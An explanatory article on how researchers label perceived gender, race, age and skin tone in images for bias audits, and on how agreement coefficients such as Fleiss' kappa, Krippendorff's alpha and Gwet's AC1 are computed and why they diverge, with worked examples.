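# Measuring agreement between annotators who label perceived gender, race, age and skin tone

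## What a perceived-identity label records

Researchers who study social bias in image generators, photo datasets and vision models need to know, for example, how many of the people pictured are women, are older or have dark skin. The pictures seldom come with that information, so researchers ask annotators to judge it from the image. These labels record perceived identity, which is the gender, race, age or skin tone an annotator attributes to a person rather than what that person says of themselves. Annotators sometimes label the same face differently, and inter-annotator agreement statistics measure how much they differ. This helps readers judge how far to trust a bias figure based on the labels.

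Suppose a team asks an image generator for "a nurse" and shows the resulting portrait to three annotators, who each choose "woman", "man" or "unclear". The portrait is the item being labeled. When a picture shows several people, each person is usually a separate item. "Woman" and "man" are substantive labels because each names an identity category, and "unclear" is an abstention. If two annotators choose "woman" and one chooses "unclear", the portrait's majority-vote label is "woman", because more than half chose it. When the team reports that 70% of its generated nurses are women, this portrait counts towards the 70% as much as one that all three annotators labeled "woman".

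If the three answers are "woman", "man" and "unclear", no label has a majority. The team must then drop the portrait, count it as unclear or ask a fourth person, and that choice can change the reported share. Projects also use different rules for merging labels. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) quote the rule used for PubFig, a database of faces. Its makers sent each labelling job to three crowdworkers and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. Under that rule, the nurse whose annotators split two to one would get no gender label.

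Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) write in *Strike a POSE* that most fairness work on image generators counts people in this way. They point out that the count is uninformative when the user has explicitly asked for a woman nurse. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) is a typical recent audit. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion and compared the share of women with US labour statistics, in which 87% of registered nurses are women. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, labelled every image as either "man" or "woman", with no other option. One of the two authors then checked 50 of the images and agreed with the program on 48. This 96% agreement is evidence that the program labels images roughly as one person would. Gupta and Brown acknowledge that a single reviewer gives no measure of inter-rater reliability,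 so it is unknown whether a second person would have agreed with the first.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used trained classifiers to label perceived gender and race for almost 200 million detected people, far too many for human annotators. They describe such labels as reproducing human judgements at scale, including their biases. The labels are therefore useful only if those human judgements are reasonably stable.

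### What the label is supposed to be a label of

The annotators' answers about the nurse could be used to estimate three things: the depicted person's self-identification, the category most observers would assign, or the full distribution of observers' answers, for instance that 60% of viewers see a woman, 25% see a man and 15% can't tell. A majority vote is a reasonable estimate of the category most observers would assign, but it discards the distribution. It reflects self-identification only to the extent that how people look to strangers matches how they describe themselves.

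A generated portrait has no real subject who can be asked how they identify. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues write in *Stable Bias* (2023) that the fictive humans in such images "have no inherent gender or ethnicity" but have features that viewers interpret as social markers. An annotator therefore can't misgender the person depicted, but can still perceive the portrait differently from nearly everyone else. An audit of two commercial generators, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), likewise treats its automatic gender labels as "consistent proxies" for perceived presentation, not as ground truth.

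Perceived identity is also the right thing to measure when the harm depends on how someone is perceived. A recruiter who skims profile photos acts on the race and age he thinks he sees. Self-reported identity would be a worse measure for a study of that recruiter, because he never learns it. But to support a claim about people's actual identities, such as "40% of the people in this dataset are women" or "this face detector misses non-binary people more often", researchers need those people's own answers.

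Researchers can easily switch between perceived and self-reported identity without noticing. Gupta and Brown say that their labels are a proxy for perceived presentation, but their benchmark comes from the Current Population Survey, a household survey in which people answer for themselves and those they live with. They are therefore comparing perceived shares with reported ones. This mismatch is a concern when the gap is two or three points, but it hardly matters for their largest gaps. For example, one Stable Diffusion version produced 22% women among its social workers, against 82% in the workforce, and no plausible difference between perceived and reported gender would close that gap.

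It makes sense to measure the spread of answers when people's reactions depend on what each person perceived. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) describes an experiment with "male", "female" and "neutral" faces for AI managers. Some participants judged the "male" face relatively feminine, some judged the "female" face relatively masculine, and judgements of the "neutral" face varied widely. The researchers therefore analysed each participant's reactions against that participant's own ratings of the face. A single majority label per face would have been wrong about the gender that some participants perceived.

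### How the wording of the question fixes the target

The wording of the answer options can keep the question on appearance. For Google's MIAP annotations (More Inclusive Annotations for People), described in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021), annotators drew a box around every person in 100,000 photographs from the Open Images dataset, where earlier labels had been "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl". They then described each person's perceived gender presentation as "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown". Because these options describe appearance, "predominantly feminine" can be a correct answer about a man.

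Schumann and colleagues deliberately left out "non-binary" because, in their view, nobody can label gender identity from an image, so the term belongs only where people can report it themselves. They also reminded annotators that norms of gender expression differ between cultures and have changed over time, and that no single feature determines the label. For example, a person may wear jewellery and still present as predominantly masculine. Annotators were to choose "unknown" when the image held too little information, but they could choose another label even when the face was not visible.

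Annotators often chose "unknown". Of 454,331 boxes, 179,612 (40%) have no substantive gender label, more than received either of the other two answers. These abstentions probably cover several situations, such as a tiny figure in a crowd, a person with their back turned, and a person in plain view whose presentation the annotator finds ambiguous. Girrbach and colleagues separate one such situation by offering "mixed" (people of different genders in the same box) as an option beside "unclear". Neither scheme has a separate answer for a person who is clearly visible and looks androgynous.

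As a precaution, Schumann and colleagues set gender presentation to "unknown" in the released MIAP file for all 28,806 boxes that annotators had marked as "young". Anyone who computes an abstention rate from that file will therefore overestimate how often annotators were unsure.

### Reliability, validity and accuracy

Reliability is the extent to which other annotators would produce the same labels. Validity is the extent to which the labels measure what the researchers say they measure. Accuracy is the share of labels that match a reference, which could be self-report, the prompt that produced the image, or the judgment of a larger panel. An accuracy figure means little unless the researchers name the reference.

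In a hypothetical example, three annotators label photographs of ten real nurses, each of whom has stated their gender. The annotators never disagree, calling eight of the nurses women and two men, but one of the eight, who has long hair and a soft face, is a man. Observed agreement, the share of annotator pairs that gave the same label, is 100%. Accuracy against self-report is 90%, and the reported share of women is 80% when it should be 70%. Adding annotators who all read long hair the same way would not correct this error and would only make the team more confident in the 80%. If the team instead wanted to know how patients see these nurses at first glance, the same thirty labels might contain no errors.

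*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, on photographs of people who had reported their own pronouns. CLIP frequently misgendered people whose hairstyles went against gender stereotypes, such as people with long hair who use "he". The study tested a model rather than a panel of annotators, but a panel has the same visual cues to go on.

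Two annotators labelled perceived gender and age in *SynPAIN* (2025), a dataset of synthetic faces with and without expressions of pain, and agreed on every sample. Fleiss' kappa, a coefficient that corrects agreement for chance, was 1.00, its maximum. The paper concludes that these labels are "unambiguous and consistently perceivable across different observers". That is true of these two annotators, but they are a small sample from which to generalise to other observers, and the faces they labelled had been generated to fit a description. The result has no bearing on self-identification, because synthetic faces have none.

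Self-reported labels of identity are the most valid, but agreement statistics don't apply to them. The photographs in Xiang and colleagues' study belong to Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains 10,318 consensual images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. These people supplied their own age, pronouns and ancestry. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) enter "No reliability tests possible" against those three attributes in the project's documentation, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet*. Only the person pictured can answer, so there is no second annotator to compare. Quality checkers could record a differing opinion beside the subject's own for visible traits such as apparent eye colour, but Xiang and colleagues told them not to do this for pronouns.

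### The objection to guessing identity from images

Xiang and colleagues created FHIBE because they object to the usual practice in computer vision fairness research. They argue that most of this research reuses images that other people collected without consent and without self-reported demographics, which leads researchers to "guess complex social constructs", such as race and gender, from pictures alone. In their view, these guesses can entrench stereotypes and undermine the validity of later analysis, and wrong guesses can cause psychological harm to the people in the pictures.

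Scheuerman and colleagues reached a related position by reading the documentation of 92 image databases used for facial analysis. Thirty-three of the databases labelled individual images with gender, and 15 of those also labelled race. Only 4 of the 33 gave a source for their gender categories or explained how annotators applied them, and only 6 of the 15 did so for race. Better documentation could fix part of the problem. Their deeper objection is that database makers use visible expression as a proxy for inner identity and present the result as neutral fact, when the judgement depends on the annotator's experience and culture.

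The usual reply is that audits often can't be done without such labels. Schumann and colleagues consider theirs "necessary" for work on unfair bias, while stressing that the labels are a third party's assessment from visual cues and that nobody should build gender or age classifiers from them. Girrbach and colleagues accept most of the objection, agreeing that race is a social construct, that perceived labels can misgender people, and that binary categories help erase non-binary people from AI datasets. They use the labels anyway because race as a construct "exists in people's minds" and has real effects, and because models learn it from their training images. To limit the harm, they analyse only whole groups. Among the critics, Scheuerman and colleagues concede that systems built without regard to race and gender also produce disparities, and Xiang and colleagues end their list of a practitioner's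 current options with not checking for bias at all.

Cost explains much of the disagreement. Sony paid its suppliers nearly $308,500, or $10.75 for each of the 28,703 images they delivered. It rejected almost two thirds of them, so each image it kept cost about $30, not counting some $450,000 in fixed costs. Even at $10.75 an image, a self-reported collection as large as the 107.5 million images with people in them that Girrbach and colleagues labelled would cost more than a billion dollars. Self-reports also contain errors. Xiang and colleagues couldn't be sure that the people who sent in photographs were the people in them, and removed 3,848 images on suspicion.

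Ten thousand good images are still very useful for testing a model on real people, though, and where a benchmark like FHIBE covers the task, the objection seems right because there is little reason to guess people's identities. But FHIBE can't show who appears in LAION-400M or in an image generator's output. The people in those pictures are out of reach or never existed, so perceived labels are almost the only ones available. If researchers claim only to measure perception, the validity objection loses most of its force, but Scheuerman and colleagues' point about who is looking still applies. "The category most observers would assign" depends on who the observers are, and three crowdworkers from one country may agree with each other and still see race differently from viewers elsewhere.

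## How agreement coefficients correct for chance

Two people who label the same portraits will give some of them the same label even if neither looks at the pictures. Gupta and Brown's reviewer agreed with DeepFace on 48 of 50 images (96%), and some of that agreement could be due to chance. How much depends on the mix of labels. If the program and the reviewer had each answered "man" for 90% of the images, about 82% of the labels would still match after both sets of answers were shuffled at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If each had answered "man" for half the images, about 50% would match.

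Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that the number of answer options also affects how often annotators agree by chance. Two annotators who pick at random between "man" and "woman" agree half the time, but adding an option such as "unclear" lowers that to a third. So 85% raw agreement in one study isn't comparable with 85% in a study that offers a different number of options.

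Agreement coefficients subtract an estimate of this expected agreement from the observed agreement. The common ones use the same formula but make different assumptions about what annotators would do by chance. For one ordinary set of answers, the result can vary from 0.71 to 0.83 depending on the assumption.

### Observed agreement on 100 portraits

Suppose a team generates 100 portraits and collects three labels for each. Each label is M for "man", W for "woman" or U for "unclear". The table shows how many portraits received each combination of labels, regardless of order.

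| Labels | Portraits | Agreeing pairs per portrait | Agreeing pairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMM | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| WWW | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| MMU | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| WWU | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| MWU | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MMW | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| MWW | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| UUM | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| UUU | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 100 | | 260 |

Of the 300 labels, 206 are "man" (68.7%), 75 are "woman" (25.0%) and 19 are "unclear" (6.3%). Here "unclear" counts as a third category, so two annotators who both choose it agree. Treating it as a missing label would give different results.

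With three annotators, a portrait can't simply be "agreed" or "not agreed", because two of them may match while the third differs. The usual solution is to count pairs. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, define the agreement on one item as the number of annotator pairs that match, divided by the number of possible pairs. In symbols:

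agreement on item i = Σₖ nᵢₖ(nᵢₖ − 1) / [c(c − 1)]

Here c is the number of annotators and nᵢₖ is the number of them who gave item i the label k. For an MMU portrait, the share of label pairs that match is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2), or one third. Observed agreement, Aₒ, is the average of this share over all items. The portraits have 300 pairs of labels, of which 260 match, so Aₒ = 0.867.

A paper that reports only "agreement" could mean the measure that gives 0.867 here, the share of portraits with unanimous labels (81%), or the share with a majority-vote label (98% if the two portraits with an "unclear" majority count).

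### The correction

Writing Aₑ for expected agreement, the formula is:

coefficient = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

The denominator of the fraction is the maximum possible agreement above chance, and the numerator is the agreement above chance that the annotators achieved. If they would match on 50% of pairs by chance but actually match on 80%, the coefficient is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

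The formula can also be written as 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), which is often easier to think about. The portraits have 40 disagreeing pairs out of 300, so their coefficients all have the form 1 − 40/E and differ only in E, the number of disagreeing pairs expected by chance.

Nobody observes E or Aₑ. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, call Aₑ "a model-dependent baseline" and warn that the word "chance" can obscure this. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from a handbook by the statistician Kilem Gwet, describes two things people may mean by chance agreement. An annotator who can't tell what to answer might pick every category with equal probability, or she might pick each about as often as she generally uses it, so that someone who mostly answers "man" also mostly guesses "man". The Brennan–Prediger coefficient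 uses equal probabilities, while Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha use the frequencies in the data. Gwet's coefficient, AC1, combines equal probabilities with an estimate of how often annotators guess.

### Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa

William Scott and Jacob Cohen proposed coefficients for two annotators, in 1955 and 1960. Scott pooled the labels of both annotators and assumed that chance answers follow the pooled shares. Cohen kept the two annotators apart and gave each their own shares. Their formulas for expected agreement are:

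Scott's pi: Aₑ = Σₖ pₖ²

Cohen's kappa: Aₑ = Σₖ p₁ₖ × p₂ₖ

Here pₖ is category k's share of all the labels, p₁ₖ its share of the first annotator's labels and p₂ₖ its share of the second's.

In an example from AgreeStat, two raters sort 100 subjects into two categories, here called "woman" and "man". Both raters choose "woman" for 35 subjects and "man" for 40, so they agree on 75%. One rater labels 55 subjects "woman" and the other labels 40. Cohen's expected agreement is 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.49, which gives a kappa of 0.510. Scott's expected agreement uses the average of the two raters' shares of "woman", 0.475, so it is 0.475² + 0.525² = 0.501, which gives a pi of 0.499.

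Cohen's kappa is never lower than Scott's pi on the same data. Two annotators who use the categories at different rates are less likely to match by chance, so Cohen's expected agreement is lower and his coefficient is higher. Critics have complained that this rewards annotators for using the categories differently. Artstein and Poesio find this less paradoxical than it sounds, and give the example of two stock analysts. An optimist who tends to say "buy" and a pessimist who tends to say "sell" will agree less often than two like-minded analysts, so their advice is less reproducible, but when they do agree on a stock, their verdict deserves more trust. Artstein and Poesio see pi as a measure of reproducibility and kappa as informative about how far to trust the judgments that annotators share.

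### Interchangeable annotators and fixed pairs

The choice between the two should depend on whether the claim is about these particular annotators or about any annotators who might do the job. Researchers sometimes check instead whether the annotators used each category as often as one another, believing that pooled coefficients only work if they did. Artstein and Poesio call this belief a misconception.

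A coefficient with pooled shares fits when the annotators are interchangeable. On a crowdwork platform, for example, three people may label one portrait and three others the next. Nobody labels enough portraits for their habits to be measured, and the researchers want to know whether another batch of workers would produce the same labels. Pooled shares also fit a small permanent group of annotators who label a sample together and then split up the remaining images, with one annotator per image. Any difference in their habits then makes the final labels depend on who happened to get which image, so it should count fully as disagreement.

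Cohen's kappa suits studies of how well two specific raters agree with each other. Gupta and Brown's check, for example, compares DeepFace with a reviewer, which were not drawn from one pool of annotators. If DeepFace assigns the label "man" more often than the reviewer does, that tendency is a property of the program, and kappa preserves it by using each rater's own share of labels to calculate chance agreement.

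Cohen's kappa also requires knowing who gave which label. Klein (2018) notes in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata* that this coefficient cannot be calculated from a table that only counts the answers per item, like the one for the 100 portraits.

To see how much the missing names could matter, suppose the same three people labelled every portrait and one of them gave 16 of the 19 "unclear" answers, the most that the table allows. Her labels might then be 62 "man", 22 "woman" and 16 "unclear", against 73, 26 and 1 for the second annotator and 71, 27 and 2 for the third. Averaging Cohen's expected agreement over the three pairs, which is one way to extend his kappa beyond two annotators, gives 0.534, compared with 0.538 when the labels are pooled. The coefficient is then 0.714 instead of 0.711, a trivial difference given how unevenly the three annotators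 used "unclear". The gap tends to shrink as annotators are added. In one study with 18 annotators, Artstein and Poesio found no difference beyond the third decimal place.

### Fleiss' kappa

In 1971 Joseph Fleiss published a coefficient for more than two annotators and called it kappa. The name has caused confusion because Fleiss pooled all the annotators' labels, as Scott had done, so with two annotators his formula gives Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. *SynPAIN* had two annotators, so the Fleiss' kappa of 1.00 it reports is a Scott's pi, though Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa both equal 1 when annotators never disagree.

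Expected agreement is again the sum of the squared pooled shares:

Fleiss' kappa: Aₑ = Σₖ pₖ²

For the portraits this is (206/300)² + (75/300)² + (19/300)² = 0.4715 + 0.0625 + 0.0040 = 0.5380. If someone wrote the 300 labels on slips of paper, drew one, put it back and drew again, the two slips would match 53.8% of the time. Nearly nine tenths of those matches would be "man" with "man". The coefficient is then:

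κ = (0.8667 − 0.5380) / (1 − 0.5380) = 0.711

### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, in which researchers sort texts or broadcasts into categories. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as 1 minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement and calculates it from a table of coincidences. Each label on an item is paired with every other label on the same item, in both orders, and each pair has a weight of 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of labels on that item. A portrait with three labels has six ordered pairs with a weight of one half each, so it adds 3 to the table, one for each label. An MMU portrait, for instance, adds 1 to the M–M cell, 1 to M–U and 1 to U–M. The 100 portraits give:

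| | M | W | U | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 191 | 5 | 10 | 206 |
| W | 5 | 65 | 5 | 75 |
| U | 10 | 5 | 4 | 19 |

The table also shows that three quarters of all disagreements involve an answer of "unclear". When one annotator answers "man", another annotator of the same portrait does so 93% of the time (191 of 206). The figure is 87% for "woman" and only 21% for "unclear".

For categories that are simply the same or different, which statisticians call nominal, Krippendorff's formula is:

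α = 1 − (n − 1) × Σ oₖₗ / Σ nₖnₗ

Here n is the number of labels that have another label to compare with, oₖₗ is the entry for categories k and l, and nₖ and nₗ are the totals for those categories. Both sums run over the pairs of different categories, taking each pair once. The portraits have 5 + 10 + 5 = 20 mismatches above the diagonal, so:

α = 1 − 299 × 20 / (206 × 75 + 206 × 19 + 75 × 19) = 1 − 5,980 / 20,789 = 0.712

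This is almost exactly Fleiss' kappa, and the small remainder has a simple cause. Krippendorff's expected disagreement corresponds to drawing two slips of paper without putting the first one back. Fleiss puts it back, so a slip can come up twice and match itself. Two annotators could never produce such a match, and including it makes expected agreement slightly too high. When every item has the same number of labels, the relation is exact:

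α = κ + (1 − κ) / n

For the portraits the added term is 0.289/300, or about 0.001. AgreeStat questions whether the adjustment has any benefit and why it should go upwards, and says that it becomes almost insignificant by ten subjects. It goes upwards because alpha's chance agreement is based on drawing labels without replacement. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers label ten items 0 or 1. They agree on six items, and fourteen of their 20 labels are 0s. Scott's pi is 0.048 and alpha is 0.095, about twice as high. Both values are low, but the example shows that ten items are not always enough to make the adjustment negligible. With hundreds of labels it is safe to ignore.

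*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) gives a useful overview of which coefficients suit which annotation tasks, from simple categories to passages of text, but two slips could mislead readers who use its formulas. First, for two annotators with no missing labels, nominal alpha is equivalent to Scott's pi apart from a small-sample term, not to Cohen's kappa as James writes. In AgreeStat's two-rater example, alpha is 0.501, pi is 0.499 and Cohen's kappa is 0.510. With ten times as many subjects in the same proportions, alpha would fall to 0.499 and Cohen's kappa would stay at 0.510. Second, James uses N for both the number of annotators and the number of items in Fleiss' kappa. If three annotators label 100 portraits, a reader who enters 100 for both numbers will give a unanimous portrait an agreement of 6/9,900 instead of 1.

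The choice between Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa matters mainly when labels are missing. Fleiss' original formula requires the same number of labels for every item, which crowdsourced datasets often lack. Krippendorff's alpha lets the number vary and drops any item with a single label, since there is nothing to compare it with. Klein describes Gwet's later extension of Fleiss' kappa, which also allows missing labels. This extension leaves single-label items out of observed agreement but still uses them to estimate the category shares.

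The two rules can give noticeably different coefficients when labels are missing. Suppose 20 of the 60 MMM portraits had received only one label, "man". Under either rule, observed agreement then comes from the other 80 portraits and falls to 0.833. Alpha also takes its category shares from those 80, where "man" makes up only 61% of the labels, and is 0.684. The extended Fleiss' kappa still uses a 69% share for "man", so its expected agreement stays at 0.538 and the coefficient drops to 0.639. The two coefficients now differ by 0.045, over forty times the difference with complete data.

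Alpha also lets researchers count some disagreements as larger than others. This is useful for age bands and skin-tone scales, where neighbouring answers are nearly right.

### Brennan–Prediger and AC1

The Brennan–Prediger coefficient has the simplest chance model. Every category is equally likely, so with q categories:

Brennan–Prediger: Aₑ = 1/q

For the portraits, q is 3, and the coefficient is (0.8667 − 0.3333) / (1 − 0.3333) = 0.800. According to AgreeStat, at least six groups of researchers developed this coefficient independently between 1945 and 1981, so it has several names, including S, the G-index and PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa).

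Scott objected in 1955 that a researcher can raise the coefficient by adding categories that nobody will use. AgreeStat dismisses this as malpractice that needs no statistical correction, but with identity labels it can easily happen in good faith. If the team had offered "non-binary" as a fourth option and no annotator had chosen it, the 300 answers would be the same, but the Brennan–Prediger coefficient would be 0.822 instead of 0.800. Fleiss' kappa and alpha would not change, because a category with no labels adds nothing to their sums.

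Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that annotators guess only some of the time. If two annotators both see a man in a portrait and say so, they haven't agreed by chance. Gwet counts agreement as chance only when at least one of the two guessed. The probability of chance agreement is therefore the probability that at least one guesses, multiplied by the probability that their labels match when that happens. With q equally likely categories, a guess matches 1/q of the time, or half the time when there are two categories.

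The probability that someone guessed is harder, because the data don't show who was guessing. Gwet approximates it by how evenly the labels spread over the categories. If everyone guessed all the time, each category would receive about the same share, so a lopsided spread suggests little guessing. (This step is disputed, since a sample with as many women as men also produces even shares.) The measure of spread is Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), divided by the largest value it can take, 1 − 1/q. Multiplying by 1/q and simplifying gives Gwet's formula:

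AC1: Aₑ = Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (q − 1)

For the portraits the sum is 0.4620, about 69% of its maximum of 0.6667. A third of 69% is 0.231, so:

AC1 = (0.8667 − 0.2310) / (1 − 0.2310) = 0.827

The 69% is better read as an index of how evenly the labels are spread across categories, which Gwet uses in place of the share of pairs that involved a guess, because nobody can measure that share. It can't be a literal estimate, because guesses would then have produced disagreement in about 46% of all pairs, and these annotators disagreed in 13%. AC1 also depends on the number of categories, so counting the unused "non-binary" category would raise it to 0.842.

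### Why one set of answers gives four values

All four coefficients for the portraits start from the same 40 disagreeing pairs.

| Coefficient | How chance answers arise | Expected agreement | Disagreeing pairs expected, of 300 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | From the pooled shares, with replacement | 0.538 | 138.6 | 0.711 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | From the pooled shares, without replacement | 0.536 | 139.1 | 0.712 |
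| Brennan–Prediger | Every category equally likely | 0.333 | 200.0 | 0.800 |
| AC1 | Equally likely guesses, fewer when the shares are uneven | 0.231 | 230.7 | 0.827 |

The same 40 disagreements produce a lower coefficient when 139 are expected by chance than when 231 are. If the 300 labels had been split evenly among the three categories, Fleiss' kappa, Brennan–Prediger and AC1 would all have had an expected agreement of one third and a value of 0.800. Alpha would have been higher by less than 0.001. As the split becomes less even, expected agreement rises for Fleiss' kappa, falls for AC1 and stays the same for Brennan–Prediger. "Man" makes up more than two thirds of the portrait labels, which is uneven enough that the highest and lowest coefficients differ by more than 0.1.

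When categories have unequal shares of the labels and annotators disagree on any item, Fleiss' kappa is always lower than Brennan–Prediger, and AC1 is always higher. This order follows from the formulas, so it is not evidence about the annotators. The three coefficients are nearly equal in AgreeStat's two-rater example, where the pooled shares are 47.5% and 52.5%. Scott's pi, the two-rater form of Fleiss' kappa, is 0.499, Brennan–Prediger is 0.500 and AC1 is 0.501.

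Menzner and Leidner conclude that the coefficients measure different things, and that researchers should choose a main coefficient in advance instead of picking the most flattering result. They also recommend reporting observed agreement and the category shares next to it. With complete data, a reader needs only those figures and the number of categories to convert Fleiss' kappa into Brennan–Prediger or AC1. Without them, a reader who finds a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 in one paper and an AC1 of 0.83 in another can't tell whether the second team's annotators agreed more often or whether both teams gave the same answers.

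## Why a skewed sample lowers kappa

Suppose the generator behind the 100 portraits had drawn fewer women, so that the 20 portraits all three annotators labelled "woman" were replaced by 20 that all three labelled "man". The annotators would still be unanimous on 81 portraits, and 260 of the 300 pairs of labels would still match. But Fleiss' kappa would fall from 0.711 to 0.357, while AC1 would rise from 0.827 to 0.851.

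Observed agreement is 0.867 in both cases, so the change in kappa comes entirely from expected agreement. "Man" now makes up 89% of the labels, up from 69%, and two labels drawn at random from the pool match 79% of the time, up from 54%. Fleiss' chance model therefore predicts only 62 disagreeing pairs, down from 139, so the annotators' 40 disagreements are a much larger share of the number expected by chance.

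Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in 1990. Many statisticians call it the kappa paradox, because kappa can be low even when annotators agree on nearly everything. Others call it the prevalence effect, because it depends on how common each category is in the labelled sample.

Bias studies often encounter this effect because they look for skewed samples. If a generator draws nearly all engineers as men, kappa for the engineers' perceived gender will be low even if the annotators are as careful as they were with an evenly mixed set of teachers. A team that calculates kappa separately for each occupation will tend to get its lowest values where the generator is most biased. If the next version draws more women engineers, kappa will go up without any change in the annotators.

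### Annotators who misread one face in twenty

A simple model separates the annotators' skill from the make-up of the sample. In this model, the correct label for each portrait is "woman" or "man", whichever most observers would choose. Nobody answers "unclear", and each annotator independently picks the wrong label for 5% of the portraits of each gender. Menzner and Leidner analyse the same model with a 10% error rate.

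Two annotators give the same label when both are right or both are wrong:

Aₒ = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

Prevalence plays no part in this, but it does affect the share of "woman" labels, q. If a share p of the portraits show women, then:

q = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p

With two categories, expected agreement is 1 − 2q(1 − q) for kappa and 2q(1 − q) for AC1. (Cohen's and Fleiss' versions of kappa coincide here, because both annotators use the categories equally often.) When half the portraits show women, q is 0.5, both expected agreements are 0.5, and both coefficients are 0.81. When only 5% show women, q is 0.095 and the coefficients separate:

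κ = (0.905 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) = 0.45

AC1 = (0.905 − 0.172) / (1 − 0.172) = 0.89

| Portraits of women | "Woman" labels | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Brennan–Prediger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.905 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| 20% | 23% | 0.905 | 0.732 | 0.853 | 0.810 |
| 10% | 14% | 0.905 | 0.605 | 0.875 | 0.810 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.905 | 0.448 | 0.885 | 0.810 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.905 | 0.144 | 0.893 | 0.810 |
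| None | 5% | 0.905 | 0.000 | 0.895 | 0.810 |

The annotators are equally accurate in every row. As the share of women shrinks, kappa falls slowly at first and then steeply once women make up less than about a tenth of the sample. AC1 rises, though by less than kappa falls, and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient does not change.

Pooling occupations can hide the effect. Suppose a team labels equal numbers of engineers and nurses, and 5% of the engineers and 95% of the nurses are women. Kappa is 0.45 within each occupation but 0.81 in the pooled sample, which is half women. Much of that 0.81 comes from annotators telling the typical nurse from the typical engineer. A team that wants to know whether its annotators can pick out the few women engineers has to look at the engineers alone.

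### The case for a low kappa

The kappa of 0.45 reflects a real weakness in the "woman" labels, even though the annotators are right 95% of the time. In a sample of 2,000 portraits of engineers, 100 are of women. One annotator correctly labels 95 of the women, but she also labels 95 of the 1,900 men (5%) "woman", so half of her "woman" labels are wrong. A second annotator agrees with only 50% of her "woman" labels, compared with 95% of her "man" labels. In an evenly mixed sample, both figures would be 90.5%. If researchers used the portraits she labelled "woman" to study how the generator depicts women engineers, half of those portraits would be of men.

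In this model kappa is exactly the share of the variance in the labels that comes from real differences between portraits, with the annotators' errors supplying the rest:

κ = 0.9² × p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)]

As women become rarer in a sample, there is less real variation to detect, but errors stay about as common. In a sample with no women, every "woman" label is an error and kappa is 0. That seems right, because such a sample can't show whether the annotators can tell women from men.

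Two annotators can agree often even when one of them gives every subject the same answer. A textbook page, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, describes an observer C who matches observer A about 80% of the time, as often as observer B does. But C answers "No" for every subject and matches A only because A often answers "No" too. Similarly, a labeller who answered "man" for all 2,000 portraits of engineers without looking would match a careful annotator on 90.5% of them, exactly as often as a second careful annotator would. Cohen's kappa would be 0 for the careful annotator and the labeller who didn't look, and 0.45 for the two careful annotators.

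### The dispute over AC1

Gwet introduced AC1 as a "more stable" coefficient in response to the kappa paradoxes. AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, another chapter of Gwet's handbook, gives the fullest defence of AC1 and calls it "paradox-resistant". Gwet objects there that kappa's expected agreement would be correct only if annotators labelled every item independently of what it showed. He argues that in practice annotators classify the easy "textbook" cases with little error and guess only on the hard ones. AC1 estimates how often annotators would agree if the items on which they matched by luck could be identified and removed from the sample.

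The 5% model gives this argument some support. An annotator who recognises 90% of the faces with certainty and tosses a coin for the others will get 5% wrong, as the model requires. At least one of two such annotators guesses on 19% of the portraits, and their labels match on half of those, so they agree by luck on 9.5% of the sample. Taking these portraits out leaves:

(0.905 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.895

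AC1 is meant to estimate this quantity, which is the same at every prevalence. AC1 is close to it when 5% of the portraits show women (0.885) but too low when half do (0.810), because Gwet's formula treats an even spread of labels as a sign of guessing. AC1 therefore estimates the quantity well in the skewed samples for which Gwet proposed it, provided that annotators who guess are equally likely to say "woman" or "man".

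Vach and Gerke (2023) argue in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that a coefficient should fall as one category comes to dominate, because high agreement is then easier to reach. They point out that, with two categories, AC1's chance term, 2q(1 − q), is the rate at which two independent annotators would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive and which explains why it rises with skew.

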